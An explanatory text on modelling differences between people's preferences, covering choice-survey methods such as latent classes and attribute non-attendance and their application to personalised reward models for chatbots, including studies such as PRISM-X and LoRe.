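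The number of choices per person also matters. In a survey about Covid vaccines, mixture models fitted to five choices per person predicted the choices of new respondents about as well as a model without mixing. Using a respondent's own five choices raised the average probability given to that person's sixth choice from 0.33 to 0.46 with the continuous model and to 0.41 with latent classes. A good fit to repeated choices by the same people is therefore weak evidence that a model will suit new users, about whom a developer knows nothing.

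### Differences in taste and in consistency

People also differ in how consistently they choose. Inconsistency shrinks all of a person's estimated weights, so it is easy to mistake for a difference in taste. Suppose two raters agree about what makes a good answer, but one reads carefully and the other rushes. A latent-class model might put them in separate classes, and an analyst might report that the hurried class cares less about every attribute, even though both raters would accept the same number of extra words to get a source.

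In 1993 the choice researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups weigh attributes differently or only differ in how consistently they choose. The analyst first fits separate weights to each group, then refits the model so that one group's weights must equal the other's times a single number. If the fit is hardly worse, the groups probably differ only in consistency. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* extends the idea to individuals, letting people differ both in their weights and in an overall multiplier. Such methods rely on the ratios between weights, so if length is the only attribute, the analyst can't tell a hurried rater from one who cares little about length.

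A related problem with ratings is that one person may use the whole scale while another rates almost everything between 60 and 80. In *Hierarchical Bayes*, Allenby and Rossi mention models that allow for such differences.

People are often inconsistent when they rate chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked to four chatbots at once, then both rated the conversations from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The top-rated chatbot was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of cases, even though people made both judgements in the same session. A model of individual preferences that predicts the favourite 65% of the time in such data may therefore have little room to improve.

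### Mixtures of reward models

Developers of reward models have borrowed the idea of latent classes. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, replace the single reward function with $K$ of them:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's request. They prove that if preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data or computing power can remove, and that the lower bound on this error rises as the groups' average preferences move further apart.

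Unlike in Kamakura and Russell's model, the shares depend on the request, and each comparison can come from a different class. The formula doesn't use information about which comparisons came from the same person, which revealed Farah's class. Shen and colleagues built their main training sets from answers scored on several attributes. For each attribute, they treated the answer with the higher score as preferred, then mixed the resulting comparisons without attribute labels. The hidden groups in these data were therefore attributes, such as humour and factual accuracy, rather than groups of people.

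After a second stage of training with 50 labelled examples per attribute, the mixture correctly predicted 82.2% of held-out preferences on RPR, one of the two datasets, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model and 78.4% for a mixture whose shares didn't depend on the request. On the other dataset, HelpSteer2, the figures were 78.3%, 76.3% and 76.0%, in the same order. When Shen and colleagues instead trained the models on a large collection of ordinary comparisons and tested them on RPR, the mixture scored 81.1% and the single model 80.0%. Much of the mixture's earlier 16-point lead over the single model on RPR therefore came from training data that deliberately combined contradictory criteria.

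Finding groups of people in such data is harder. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way comparisons alone may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences and suggest collecting richer responses. They also developed a version of the two-step latent-class procedure that trains a separate chatbot for each type of user. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that this method is complicated and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires extra assumptions.

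A developer must also decide whether to recruit more raters or ask each one for more comparisons. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error over the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is lowest when each comes from a new rater. But a developer can learn almost nothing about a rater's weights from one comparison, so personalising a chatbot requires many raters and repeated choices from each. Barreto and colleagues' method needs fewer choices because it gives each person weights on a small set of shared, learned features.

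### Evidence on personal reward models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight approaches on three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and a method that also learned from other users did up to 6% better. Both methods clearly beat a single model for everyone on the two datasets with artificial users, who never contradict themselves. The third dataset consists of human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. On data from its five most prolific raters, nearly all the methods, including the single model, performed about equally well.

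Their results also show a drawback of learning from other users. One artificial user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single model did not capture this user's preferences, a separate model did, and the method that shared information between users captured them only partly.

The PRISM-X experiment provides better evidence about real people. Two years after the PRISM survey, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, to compare four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. The first was the unmodified model. The second had extra training on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third had the same kind of training plus a code for each participant, learned from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant, such as their age and a summary of their earlier preferences.

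| Chatbot | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled data. Personal training added 1.46 rating points on a 100-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain. The difference in favourite first answers was borderline significant, and after a full conversation people did not rank either of the two chatbots first significantly more often.

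Some of the improvement from training came from longer answers. The two trained chatbots gave longer first answers than the unmodified one, and each extra hundred characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues held length constant, the advantage of pooled training shrank considerably, but personal training kept a significant lead over the unmodified chatbot. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter answers. The chatbots given these descriptions were also small by current standards, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the most advanced models.

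Simulated participants would have been a poor substitute for real ones in this test. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the transcripts of their four conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Its overall ranking of the chatbots was nearly right, but it put pooled training ahead of personal training, reversing the comparison that shows whether individual data help.

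The gain from personal training may be small because people largely agree about what makes a good answer. It may also be small because most PRISM participants had supplied few comparisons, so shrinkage would keep their personal estimates close to the average. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people with different tastes may ask about different things, so a pooled model that adapts to the request is already partly adapting to the person. If so, personal data should help most when people who want different answers ask the same question. A change in tastes probably doesn't explain the small gain, since 92% of participants said that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

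## When people ignore an attribute they were shown

A latent-class model of the credit-card survey might find a group of respondents who put almost no weight on the annual fee. They may be rich enough not to mind it, have skipped it to save time, or object to fees on principle and refuse to consider them. Researchers call all three cases attribute non-attendance, because the respondents chose without taking account of an attribute the survey showed them. The three reasons lead to much the same choices, but the analyst should draw different conclusions from each.

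### Why people ignore attributes

Lew and Whitehead, in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, trace the subject back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people choose as well as their limited time, attention and knowledge allow. Reading takes effort, so a respondent can sensibly stop when the next attribute is unlikely to change her mind. Earlier research on complicated surveys had assumed that respondents try to use all the information and make more mistakes as the amount grows. Mistakes add noise, which shrinks every weight by about the same proportion, whereas skipping an attribute lowers its weight relative to the others. In a 2004 study, DeShazo and Fermo varied the number of options and attributes and found strong evidence that people skip information.

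*Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports the reasons respondents gave for ignoring an attribute. Some said it made no difference to them. Their weight on it is zero, so an analyst who drops their answers will overstate how much the population cares about it. Others said they had ignored it to make the choices easier, but their choices showed that they had still given it some weight. The remaining reasons were closer to protest. For example, someone who thinks polluters should pay to clean up a river may refuse to consider the tax that a survey attaches to the clean-up. Her choices then reveal almost nothing about how much the money matters to her.

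The design of a survey also affects how many attributes people ignore. *Attribute Processing as a Behavioural Strategy in Choice Making* (Hensher, 2012) describes an experiment with 16 versions of a survey, which differed in the number of options, attributes and levels and in how far apart the levels were. Respondents reported using more attributes when each had few levels and the levels were far apart. A commuter who ignores a 20 pence difference between two fares might pay close attention to a difference of five pounds, so a finding that people ignore fares applies only to the range of fares they saw.

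### How non-attendance biases the weights

Suppose 60% of respondents put a weight of −1.0 on each extra ten dollars of annual fee, and the other 40% ignore the fee. When two cards differ only by ten dollars in their fees, people in the first group pick the cheaper one 73% of the time and people in the second group pick it half the time. Overall, the cheaper card wins

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.639$$

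of the choices. A logit with one weight for everybody turns this into a weight of −ln(0.639 / 0.361), or about −0.57. No respondent has that weight.

The error carries over to willingness to pay, which economists calculate by dividing the weight on a benefit by the size of the weight on cost. If everyone puts a weight of 1.0 on baggage insurance, the people who consider the fee would pay ten dollars for it, but the pooled weights imply 1.0 / 0.57 = 1.76 units of ten dollars, or 17.60 dollars. The people who ignore the fee have no sensible figure, because dividing by their zero weight on cost makes their willingness to pay infinite.

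If people ignore the insurance instead, the error is in the other direction. When 40% ignore the insurance and everybody considers the fee, the estimate is 5.70 dollars. If those 40% really have no use for insurance, the true average is six dollars and the estimate is close. The estimate is far too low if they would have wanted insurance but didn't read that line.

The estimated weights also depend on whether the same people ignore the attribute every time. In *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?*, Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff (2013) simulated respondents who each made five choices between options with four attributes. One attribute was ignored in 20%, 40% or 60% of the choices. When the same people ignored it throughout, only that attribute's estimated weight was wrong. When people ignored it in some choices but not in others, all the estimated weights were wrong, and the errors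 grew with the share of choices in which it was ignored.

Their model let the weight on the ignored attribute differ between people, so it could give somebody who never considered the attribute a weight near zero. But it kept each person's weight the same across choices. Any change in a person's weight from one choice to the next acts like extra noise, so it shrinks every weight. Mariel and colleagues add that in all the available studies, respondents did not always ignore the same attributes.

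### Detecting it

The most direct way to find out which attributes people ignored is to ask them. Lew and Whitehead identify a 2005 survey of commuters by Hensher, Rose and Greene as one of the first published studies of non-attendance. After making their choices, the commuters said which attributes they had ignored. The researchers set each person's weights on those attributes to zero and re-estimated the remaining weights, which lowered the estimates of willingness to pay.

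In the simulations by Mariel and colleagues, this correction removed the bias, but the simulated respondents reported their behaviour perfectly. Real respondents may say that they ignored an attribute when they only gave it little weight, as the people who wanted to make their choices easier did. A question at the end of the survey also misses attributes that people ignored only some of the time. Asking after every choice would catch those, but might prompt people to pay more attention to the attribute in the next choice.

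Analysts can instead infer non-attendance from the choices. In 2009 Scarpa and colleagues introduced a latent-class logit that fixes the weight of an ignored attribute at zero. For a survey with only a fee and insurance, it has four classes: people who consider both, only the fee, only the insurance, or neither. The model uses the same fee weight for everyone who considers the fee. The analyst estimates the weights and the share of people in each class. The number of classes doubles with every attribute and would reach 4,096 for the credit-card survey, so analysts usually simplify the model. They may allow only some combinations, or assume that ignoring one attribute is unrelated to ignoring another.

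This method needs no extra questions, so analysts can apply it to old data as long as each person made several choices. But it has no class for people whose attention varies. Mariel and colleagues tested a related method, which flags people whose estimated weight for an attribute is small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. It worked only for people who ignored an attribute in every choice.

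Eye tracking records what people look at, without relying on their memories or on a model of their choices. In *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, Grebitus and Roosen (2018) used it in two laboratory experiments with 109 and 117 people. Participants overlooked entire options as well as single attributes, and they ignored more attributes when there were more options. But in Hensher's experiment, respondents said they considered more attributes when they had more options to compare. This may be because people overstate how much they read when there is more to read, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

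If a respondent never looks at the fee, it probably didn't influence her choice. But she can also read the fee and then disregard it. Eye tracking will therefore miss many people who are indifferent to an attribute or protest against it, and is best at finding those who skip it to save effort.

Some researchers use a much simpler check, which is to look for people who pick the same option every time. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on how to display public transport fares, 11.3% of respondents did this across all eight choices. The main estimates hardly changed in a test of whether these people were responsible for the results. But this check finds only the most obvious cases, because someone who ignores fares but compares travel times will still switch between options.

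### How common it is

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) summarizes earlier reviews. In one review of 32 articles from 2008 to 2023, an average of 47% of respondents considered every attribute, 42% ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30% ignored cost. The share ignoring cost varied widely, from 0% to 78%. In another review, of 20 environmental studies, between 60% and 90% of respondents ignored cost. These reviews cover articles that set out to study non-attendance, so the rates may be higher than in a typical survey.

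Most researchers don't check whether people ignored an attribute. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 articles based on choice experiments in six leading journals of environmental and resource economics between 2021 and 2025. Forty-eight didn't mention non-attendance, and only two made methods for dealing with it a main part of the analysis. In one of the two, on restoring prairie grassland, the largest class of respondents (40%) ignored only the cost, and the ordinary model overstated willingness to pay. In the other, on fisheries in the Great Lakes, correcting for non-attendance lowered willingness to pay for small improvements and raised it for large ones.

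Hindsley and colleagues re-analysed two older surveys to show what such a correction can do. They used a simple version of the latent-class model in which respondents in one class consider every attribute and those in the other ignore them all, which amounts to choosing at random.

In the first survey, 906 people in Florida voted on plans to restore wetlands, oyster beds and other parts of Sarasota Bay in return for a one-off tax. The model put about a quarter of them in the class that ignores everything (24% in the text, 26% in the table of results). Willingness to pay for each improvement fell by 15 to 20%, because the weight on the tax grew by 50% while the weights on the improvements grew by only 20 to 28%. The fall was not inevitable, since this class ignores benefits as well as costs.

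The second survey asked 485 anglers to choose between fishing trips that differed in price, length, boat size, the captain's reputation and how many fish of various species they could keep. The model put 45% of them in the class that ignores every attribute, but four of the seven estimates of willingness to pay went up. The value of a captain with a known reputation rose by 38%, while the value of a full-day trip fell by 20%. So the bias can go in either direction, although most earlier comparisons had found that failing to account for non-attendance inflates willingness to pay. In both re-analyses, most of the changes are smaller than the standard errors of the new estimates, so their exact size is uncertain.

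### People who care a little

A class with a weight of zero may also include people who give the attribute a small weight, because the latent-class model allows each person only zero or the full weight. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that many published rates of non-attendance are too high for this reason.

In the credit-card example, suppose the 40% who ignored the fee instead have a weight of −0.2, so that nobody ignores it, and each person chooses twice between cards whose fees differ by ten dollars. A model with a zero class fits these choices perfectly, yet it wrongly puts 24% of people in the class that ignores the fee and gives everybody else a weight of −0.89. More choices per person would make the error worse, raising that share towards 40%, because −0.2 is much closer to zero than to the other group's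 weight of −1.0.

The mistake also distorts willingness to pay. People with a weight of −0.2 would pay 50 dollars for the insurance, which makes the true average 26 dollars. An analyst who believes that they ignored the fee will leave them out, although they would pay the most, and report about 11 dollars for the rest.

Hess and colleagues tested their argument on three surveys: 368 rail and bus commuters in Britain, 996 British rail commuters, and 915 people who answered a survey by the airline LAN. They first replaced the zero with a second weight that the model could estimate freely. If large numbers of people had ignored an attribute, this weight should have been near zero. It was clearly different from zero for five of the six attributes in the first survey, three of five in the second and five of seven in the third. In the first survey, just over half of the commuters still gave fare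 some weight, about one-fourteenth as much as the others did.

The researchers then restored the zero class and let everyone else's weights vary continuously, as in a mixed logit. The table shows the share of people each version of the model put in the zero class for some attributes.

| Survey | Attribute | One weight for everybody else | Varying weights for everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus | Fare | 44% | 0% |
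| Rail and bus | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Rail | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail | Reserved seat | 37% | 19% |
| Rail | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The rates fell most for fares and travel times, which few travellers can ignore. They stayed high for extras such as wifi, which many people may have no use for. Hess and colleagues accept that some of the remaining non-attendance is real, and adding a zero class to the mixed logit improved its fit in all three surveys. They also warn that if only a few people ignore an attribute, a model without a zero class may group them with people who care a little and so fail to detect them.

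### Keeping or dropping the zero class

Later work has mostly supported the criticism while trying to distinguish the two kinds of people. Yoo (2012), in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*, had already used simulated examples to show how ordinary differences in taste can look like non-attendance. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, spread people over a grid of possible weights and estimated both the position of the grid points and the share of people at each, which avoided assuming a shape for the distribution of weights. Their model allows weights of zero but does not require them. In a study of travel choices, its estimates still showed patterns of non-attendance, and it predicted held-out choices better than models with a continuous distribution of weights.

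Arora, Quaife and Hanson (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, also used a more flexible mixture. They concluded that it could separate health workers who ignored an attribute from those who valued it only slightly, and that conventional latent-class models overstate non-attendance. Rates of non-attendance differed between types of health worker, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a difference in what they want from a job.

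Hess and colleagues suggest it may sometimes be better to drop the zero class and let a continuous distribution cover everybody. This creates a problem when the attribute is cost. Analysts often assume the weight on cost follows a lognormal distribution, which never reaches zero but can come very close. Somebody whose weight on ten dollars is −0.01 would apparently pay 1,000 dollars for baggage insurance, and a few such people can dominate the average. In the survey of rail and bus commuters, the ordinary logit gave an estimate of £2.16 for an hour's saving in travel time, while the mixed logit gave an average of £6.00 with a standard deviation of almost £30.

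Rollins (2023) found in *Investigating cost non-attendance as a driver of inflated welfare estimates* that a zero class for cost can solve this. Adding one to a model with lognormal cost weights reduced the average estimates to about one-seventeenth of their previous size, which was 10% below those from a model with a single cost weight. A plausible average doesn't prove that the people in the zero class ignored the cost, though, because some of them may be willing to pay a lot.

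Hindsley and colleagues acknowledge that non-attendance is hard to distinguish from differences in taste. They still recommend models that allow for both, because an ordinary mixed logit doesn't model non-attendance explicitly. That seems right, but the results depend on the assumed distribution of weights, and a few choices per person aren't enough to determine that distribution.

### Raters who skip text or don't check facts

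A rater comparing two chatbot answers gets no list of attributes, and finding them in the text can take far more work than reading a listed fee. She can see at a glance which answer is longer, but may have to look things up to tell which is more accurate. Some attributes may appear only in a paragraph she never reaches. Researchers have measured how people read chatbot answers while rating them, but the effect of unread text and unchecked facts on a reward model's weights is so far inferred from the survey research.

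Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 online workers as they asked chatbots about topics they had chosen and judged the answers. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the person was looking. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back over the earlier text, and some barely read the answer. Ordinary raters may skip more, because the researchers removed 24 workers after quality checks that included how much of the text each person had viewed.

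Chang and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers each person preferred in 695 side-by-side comparisons. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time. A model that used gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time, but this figure is probably a little too high because they had selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including the ones they later tested the model on. With all the measurements, the model was right 61% of the time.

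People tended to prefer the answer they had read further into. Leaving part of the other answer unread may not be why they rejected it, since people also keep reading an answer because they like it. Webcams are less precise than laboratory eye trackers, and the mouse followed people's gaze closely only in longer answers, where they had to scroll. Even perfect tracking would show that a rater had read a false statement but not whether she had checked it.

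Unchecked facts could distort a reward model considerably. Suppose every rater gives a correct fact a weight of 2.0 when she knows which answer contains it, but checks in only 30% of comparisons. If two answers differ only in that fact, the correct one will win 61% of the time, and the reward model will learn a weight of about 0.47. Suppose the raters also give each extra hundred words a weight of 0.4 and always notice length. They value the correct fact as much as 500 extra words, but the reward model will score it the same as about 116.

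In this example the same person checks some answers and not others, which is the kind of non-attendance that Mariel and colleagues couldn't detect from choices. A developer could test for it by telling a random half of the raters which statements are false. If the weight on accuracy is much higher in that half, the other raters probably cared about accuracy but hadn't checked. But the warning might also make errors seem more important than they otherwise would, so the higher weight wouldn't necessarily be the right one.

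### What people say they used

Developers could also ask raters which features they considered. In PRISM, people's stated priorities were poor predictors of which text features they rewarded, but poor measurement of the features may explain that. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), using features that needed no interpretation. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons. The 132 people who completed five sessions then scored and ranked the facts by how much each had influenced them, and could describe their strategy in writing. The researchers compared these reports with how much each fact contributed to the predictions of a model fitted to that person's choices.

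The scores differed most from the fitted model among people who answered most consistently when shown the same pair again. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people relied on very few facts but reported that more had mattered. The difference between groups was borderline significant, and the rankings and written descriptions showed no significant difference.

Some of the gap may come from the scale, which ran from −3 to 3, so the strongest influence could score at most three times as much as the weakest one above zero. A person who decided almost entirely by the number of years a patient would gain could show that only by scoring every other fact as zero. But if she gave those facts a small weight, as many of the commuters did with fares, she would have been right to say that they influenced her.

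The more consistent people also came to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have skipped the rest because they were tired, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore the change if the cause was fatigue and follow it if people had formed a clearer view. It's impossible to tell which it was from the choices alone, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

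## Learning the dimensions from the choices

Asking raters for their reasons helps only if they can put those reasons into words. An analyst can also look for patterns in what people like. If raters who like one answer also tend to like another, the two probably share something that matters to them, even if nobody has named it. Thurstone's factor analysis turns such patterns into dimensions. The method is easiest to follow with survey ratings, which are simpler to analyse than choices.

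### Factors and principal components

Suppose several hundred people rate how strongly they agree that a chatbot should cite its sources, mention exceptions and admit when it is unsure. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. A factor model explains this with an unobserved property of each person, perhaps a liking for caution, that influences all three ratings. Person $u$'s rating of statement $i$ is

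$$x_{ui} = \mu_i + \sum_k \lambda_{ik} f_{uk} + e_{ui}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the statement's average rating, $f_{uk}$ is the person's score on factor $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{ik}$ is how strongly the statement reflects that factor. The last term, the unique error, covers anything that affects only this rating, such as a careless click or a dislike of footnotes.

The analyst sees only the ratings and has to infer the loadings from them. If there is one factor, and the ratings and the factor all have a standard deviation of one, the correlation between two statements equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore produce correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and only those loadings (or the same ones with every sign reversed) produce them. With four statements, four loadings have to account for six correlations, so the model can turn out to be wrong.

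Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, but it finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most from person to person, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It has no term for unique error, so it fits all the variation in the ratings, not just the part they share. In the example, the first component has loadings of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.77 and accounts for 66% of the total variance, compared with 50% for the factor, because the component includes some of the unique error.

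The two methods differ most when the answers to a question vary a lot but correlate little with the other answers. Suppose the survey also asks how many hours a week people use a chatbot, and the replies range from 0 to 100 but are unrelated to the ratings. Unless the analyst rescales the data, the first principal component will consist almost entirely of hours. A factor model would treat the variation in hours as unique error, because none of the ratings vary with it.

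### Maps and ideal points

To predict choices from the brand maps of the late 1960s, an analyst has to represent each person's preferences on the map. One way is to give each person a direction and assume that she prefers the brands furthest along it, which amounts to scoring each brand by a weighted sum of its coordinates. In unfolding models, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, each person instead has an ideal point and prefers the brands closest to it.

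Suppose four answers to the rice question have 50, 150, 270 and 420 words, and a rater's ideal length is 200. She ranks the answers by their distance from 200, so the 150-word answer comes first, followed by those with 270, 50 and 420 words. Folding the line at 200 and reading outwards from the fold gives the same order. The analyst sees only such rankings and has to unfold them to recover the line. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, but ideal points on a single line can produce at most seven of them, so a varied set of rankings will soon show whether one dimension is enough.

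Ideal points still fit the general formula for decomposing a preference. If $b$ is the answer's position and $z$ is the rater's ideal point, the value of the answer is

$$-(b - z)^2 = -b^2 + 2zb - z^2$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of $b^2$ and $b$. Every rater gives $b^2$ a weight of −1 and gives $b$ a weight of $2z$, which is specific to her.

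### Brand positions and household tastes

Supermarket scanners gave researchers years of purchase records, which let them map brands without asking shoppers anything. If households often switch between two brands but rarely buy a third, the first two are probably close together on the map. Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, gives the example of a map of cars, with Mercedes near BMW, Ford trucks near Chevrolet trucks, and a wide gap between the two pairs. An ordinary logit treats all brands as equally dissimilar, so it predicts that a price cut by Mercedes would take the same proportion of sales from BMW as from Ford trucks.

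Terry Elrod developed the first factor-analytic choice model in 1988. As Rutz and Sonnier (2011), in *The Evolution of Internal Market Structure*, explain, it splits household $i$'s liking for brand $j$, apart from price and promotions, into

$$\alpha_{ij} = a_{j1} w_{i1} + a_{j2} w_{i2}$$

where the $a$'s are the brand's position on two dimensions and the $w$'s are the household's weights. Both are unknown. This is the factor model with brands in place of survey questions: the positions act as loadings and the household's weights as factor scores. But the analyst doesn't observe how much a household likes each brand, only which one it buys.

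The model has a single solution only after the analyst adds some restrictions. Only differences between brands affect choices, so she fixes one brand at zero. She also fixes the scale of the weights. She then has to choose a rotation, because rotating the whole map changes the axes without changing the predictions.

In return, the model needs far fewer parameters. Describing how tastes for 20 brands vary together takes 190 parameters without factors, but only 38 loadings with two factors. Keane reports that three factors or fewer describe most product markets well, even those with many brands.

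Elrod and Keane (1995), in *A Factor-Analytic Probit Model for Representing the Market Structure in Panel Data*, estimated brand positions and household tastes together from detergent purchases. Their model fitted the data and predicted purchases better than several other models, including Elrod's earlier model and a latent-class model. It also produced a more plausible map of the brands.

The most informative comparison was with the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which has no map. It gives each household its own probability of buying each brand but doesn't treat any two brands as especially alike. Elrod and Keane's model was the only map-based one to beat it, and they concluded that the others could not claim to have recovered the structure of the market. Their study covered a single product, but the same comparison would be useful for any learned basis, because beating a model that treats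 everyone alike shows only that people differ. To show that its dimensions are right, a model also has to beat one that allows for differences between people but has no dimensions.

Rutz and Sonnier analysed four years of malt-beverage purchases and found that most brands' positions on the learned dimensions had changed, partly because of advertising. Letting the positions change improved predictions, while fixing them biased the estimates. They argue that learned dimensions mostly capture "soft" perceptions, because shoppers often can't tell competing products apart in blind tastings. Similarly, raters might find a phrase friendly in a new chatbot but formulaic a year later, and a dimension learned from the early ratings would then be out of date.

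### Low-rank reward models

Thousands of households buy the same detergent, but often only one person judges a particular chatbot answer. Developers therefore calculate an answer's position from its text, which also works for new answers.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with an existing reward model, which turns each request and answer into 4,096 numbers. They keep this list of features, $e(y)$, frozen and learn how to convert it into a few dimensions:

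$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, v_k^\top e(y)$$

Each $v_k$ is a list of 4,096 coefficients that all raters share, so $v_k^\top e(y)$ is the answer's position on dimension $k$. The model is called low-rank because $K$ is small. With five dimensions and 643 raters, it has about 24,000 parameters, whereas a separate set of coefficients for every rater would take 2.6 million.

The fitting procedure adjusts the dimensions and all the raters' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new rater, the developer keeps the dimensions fixed and estimates only her $K$ weights, which may take only a few comparisons.

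LoRe also requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so every rater is a blend of $K$ prototypes. If one prototype gives each extra hundred words a weight of +1 and another gives it −1, a rater who is 80% the first and 20% the second has a weight of 0.6. No rater's weight can fall outside the range of the prototypes' weights, just as nobody's weight in a latent-class model can fall outside the range of the classes' weights. With only one prototype, all raters would have identical preferences.

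PAL, an earlier reward model that Bose and colleagues use for comparison, applies the same restriction to ideal points. In one version, each rater's ideal point is a blend of several prototype points, and an answer's score depends on its squared distance from the rater's ideal point.

In tests with simulated raters whose tastes differed widely, LoRe predicted 93.8% of held-out choices, compared with 86.4% for a single reward model. But the simulated raters were blends of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that added up to one, so they fitted LoRe's assumptions exactly. On PRISM, LoRe's published accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model, which is surprisingly high given that each rater supplied fewer than four training comparisons on average.

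The published accuracies were unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code formatted the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick out the rejected answer by its punctuation. The held-out pairs had the same punctuation, so testing on them did not reveal the mistake. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the reward model it started from.

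They add that private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies. It isn't clear by how much, since the highest published figure for PRISM was 71%, not 98%. Until someone repeats the original experiments with corrected data, the published accuracies are weak evidence that LoRe improves predictions for real people.

Barreto and colleagues train a whole language model along with the raters' weights instead of freezing the features, so their reward-feature model can learn properties that the original features would have missed. They tested it on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. They did not give the model this list of properties, but after ten comparisons from a new rater it predicted about 70% of that rater's choices.

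For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices and then fitted new weights on its last layer for each rater. The adjusted models predicted no better than the unadjusted one, which suggests that features learned from pooled preferences can lack the information needed to tell people apart. Barreto and colleagues tested the model with existing reward models in place of real users, and kept only the comparisons on which at least three of those models disagreed with the majority.

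### Principal components of answer pairs

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, propose a quicker way to find dimensions. They subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one in each of about 550,000 comparisons, then apply principal component analysis to all the differences. Each component is a direction in the features and serves as a separate reward model, which scores an answer by how far it lies in that direction. They call these Decomposed Reward Models.

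These components show how pairs of answers differ most, which may have little to do with why people prefer one to the other. Suppose the difference in length within a pair has a standard deviation of 3 (in hundreds of words), the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. Length then accounts for 97% of the variance and becomes the first component. But if each extra hundred words adds 0.05 to an answer's value for raters and each unit of accuracy adds 3, a typical difference in length changes the value by 0.15, a tenth of the 1.5 from a typical difference in accuracy.

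The raters' choices hardly affect the components. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of every number in the difference, but principal component analysis uses products of pairs of these numbers, which stay the same. The choices can affect the components only through the average difference, which the analyst usually subtracts first. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method maximises variance without supervision and that its connection with preference learning is approximate. They also note that the sign of a component is arbitrary, so a developer has to consider both directions of each one.

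Preferences come in at the next step. To adapt the components to a new user, Luo and colleagues take a few of that user's comparisons, measure how badly each component predicts them, and give the better ones more weight:

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss of component $i$ on those comparisons.

They tested this on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison concerns a particular quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, so each quality took the place of a user. With features from a small reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B, the first component had the best overall accuracy, but other components did better on most individual qualities. The tenth, for example, got 96.4% of the comparisons about humour right, while an ordinary reward model with the same features got 69.0%. The components' scores on individual qualities are somewhat inflated, because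 the researchers used the test data to pick the best of 100 components for each quality.

Comparing the components with random directions is more informative. The table shows accuracy on RPR when both methods used 100 directions and received five comparisons for each quality. It gives the better result where Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random direction.

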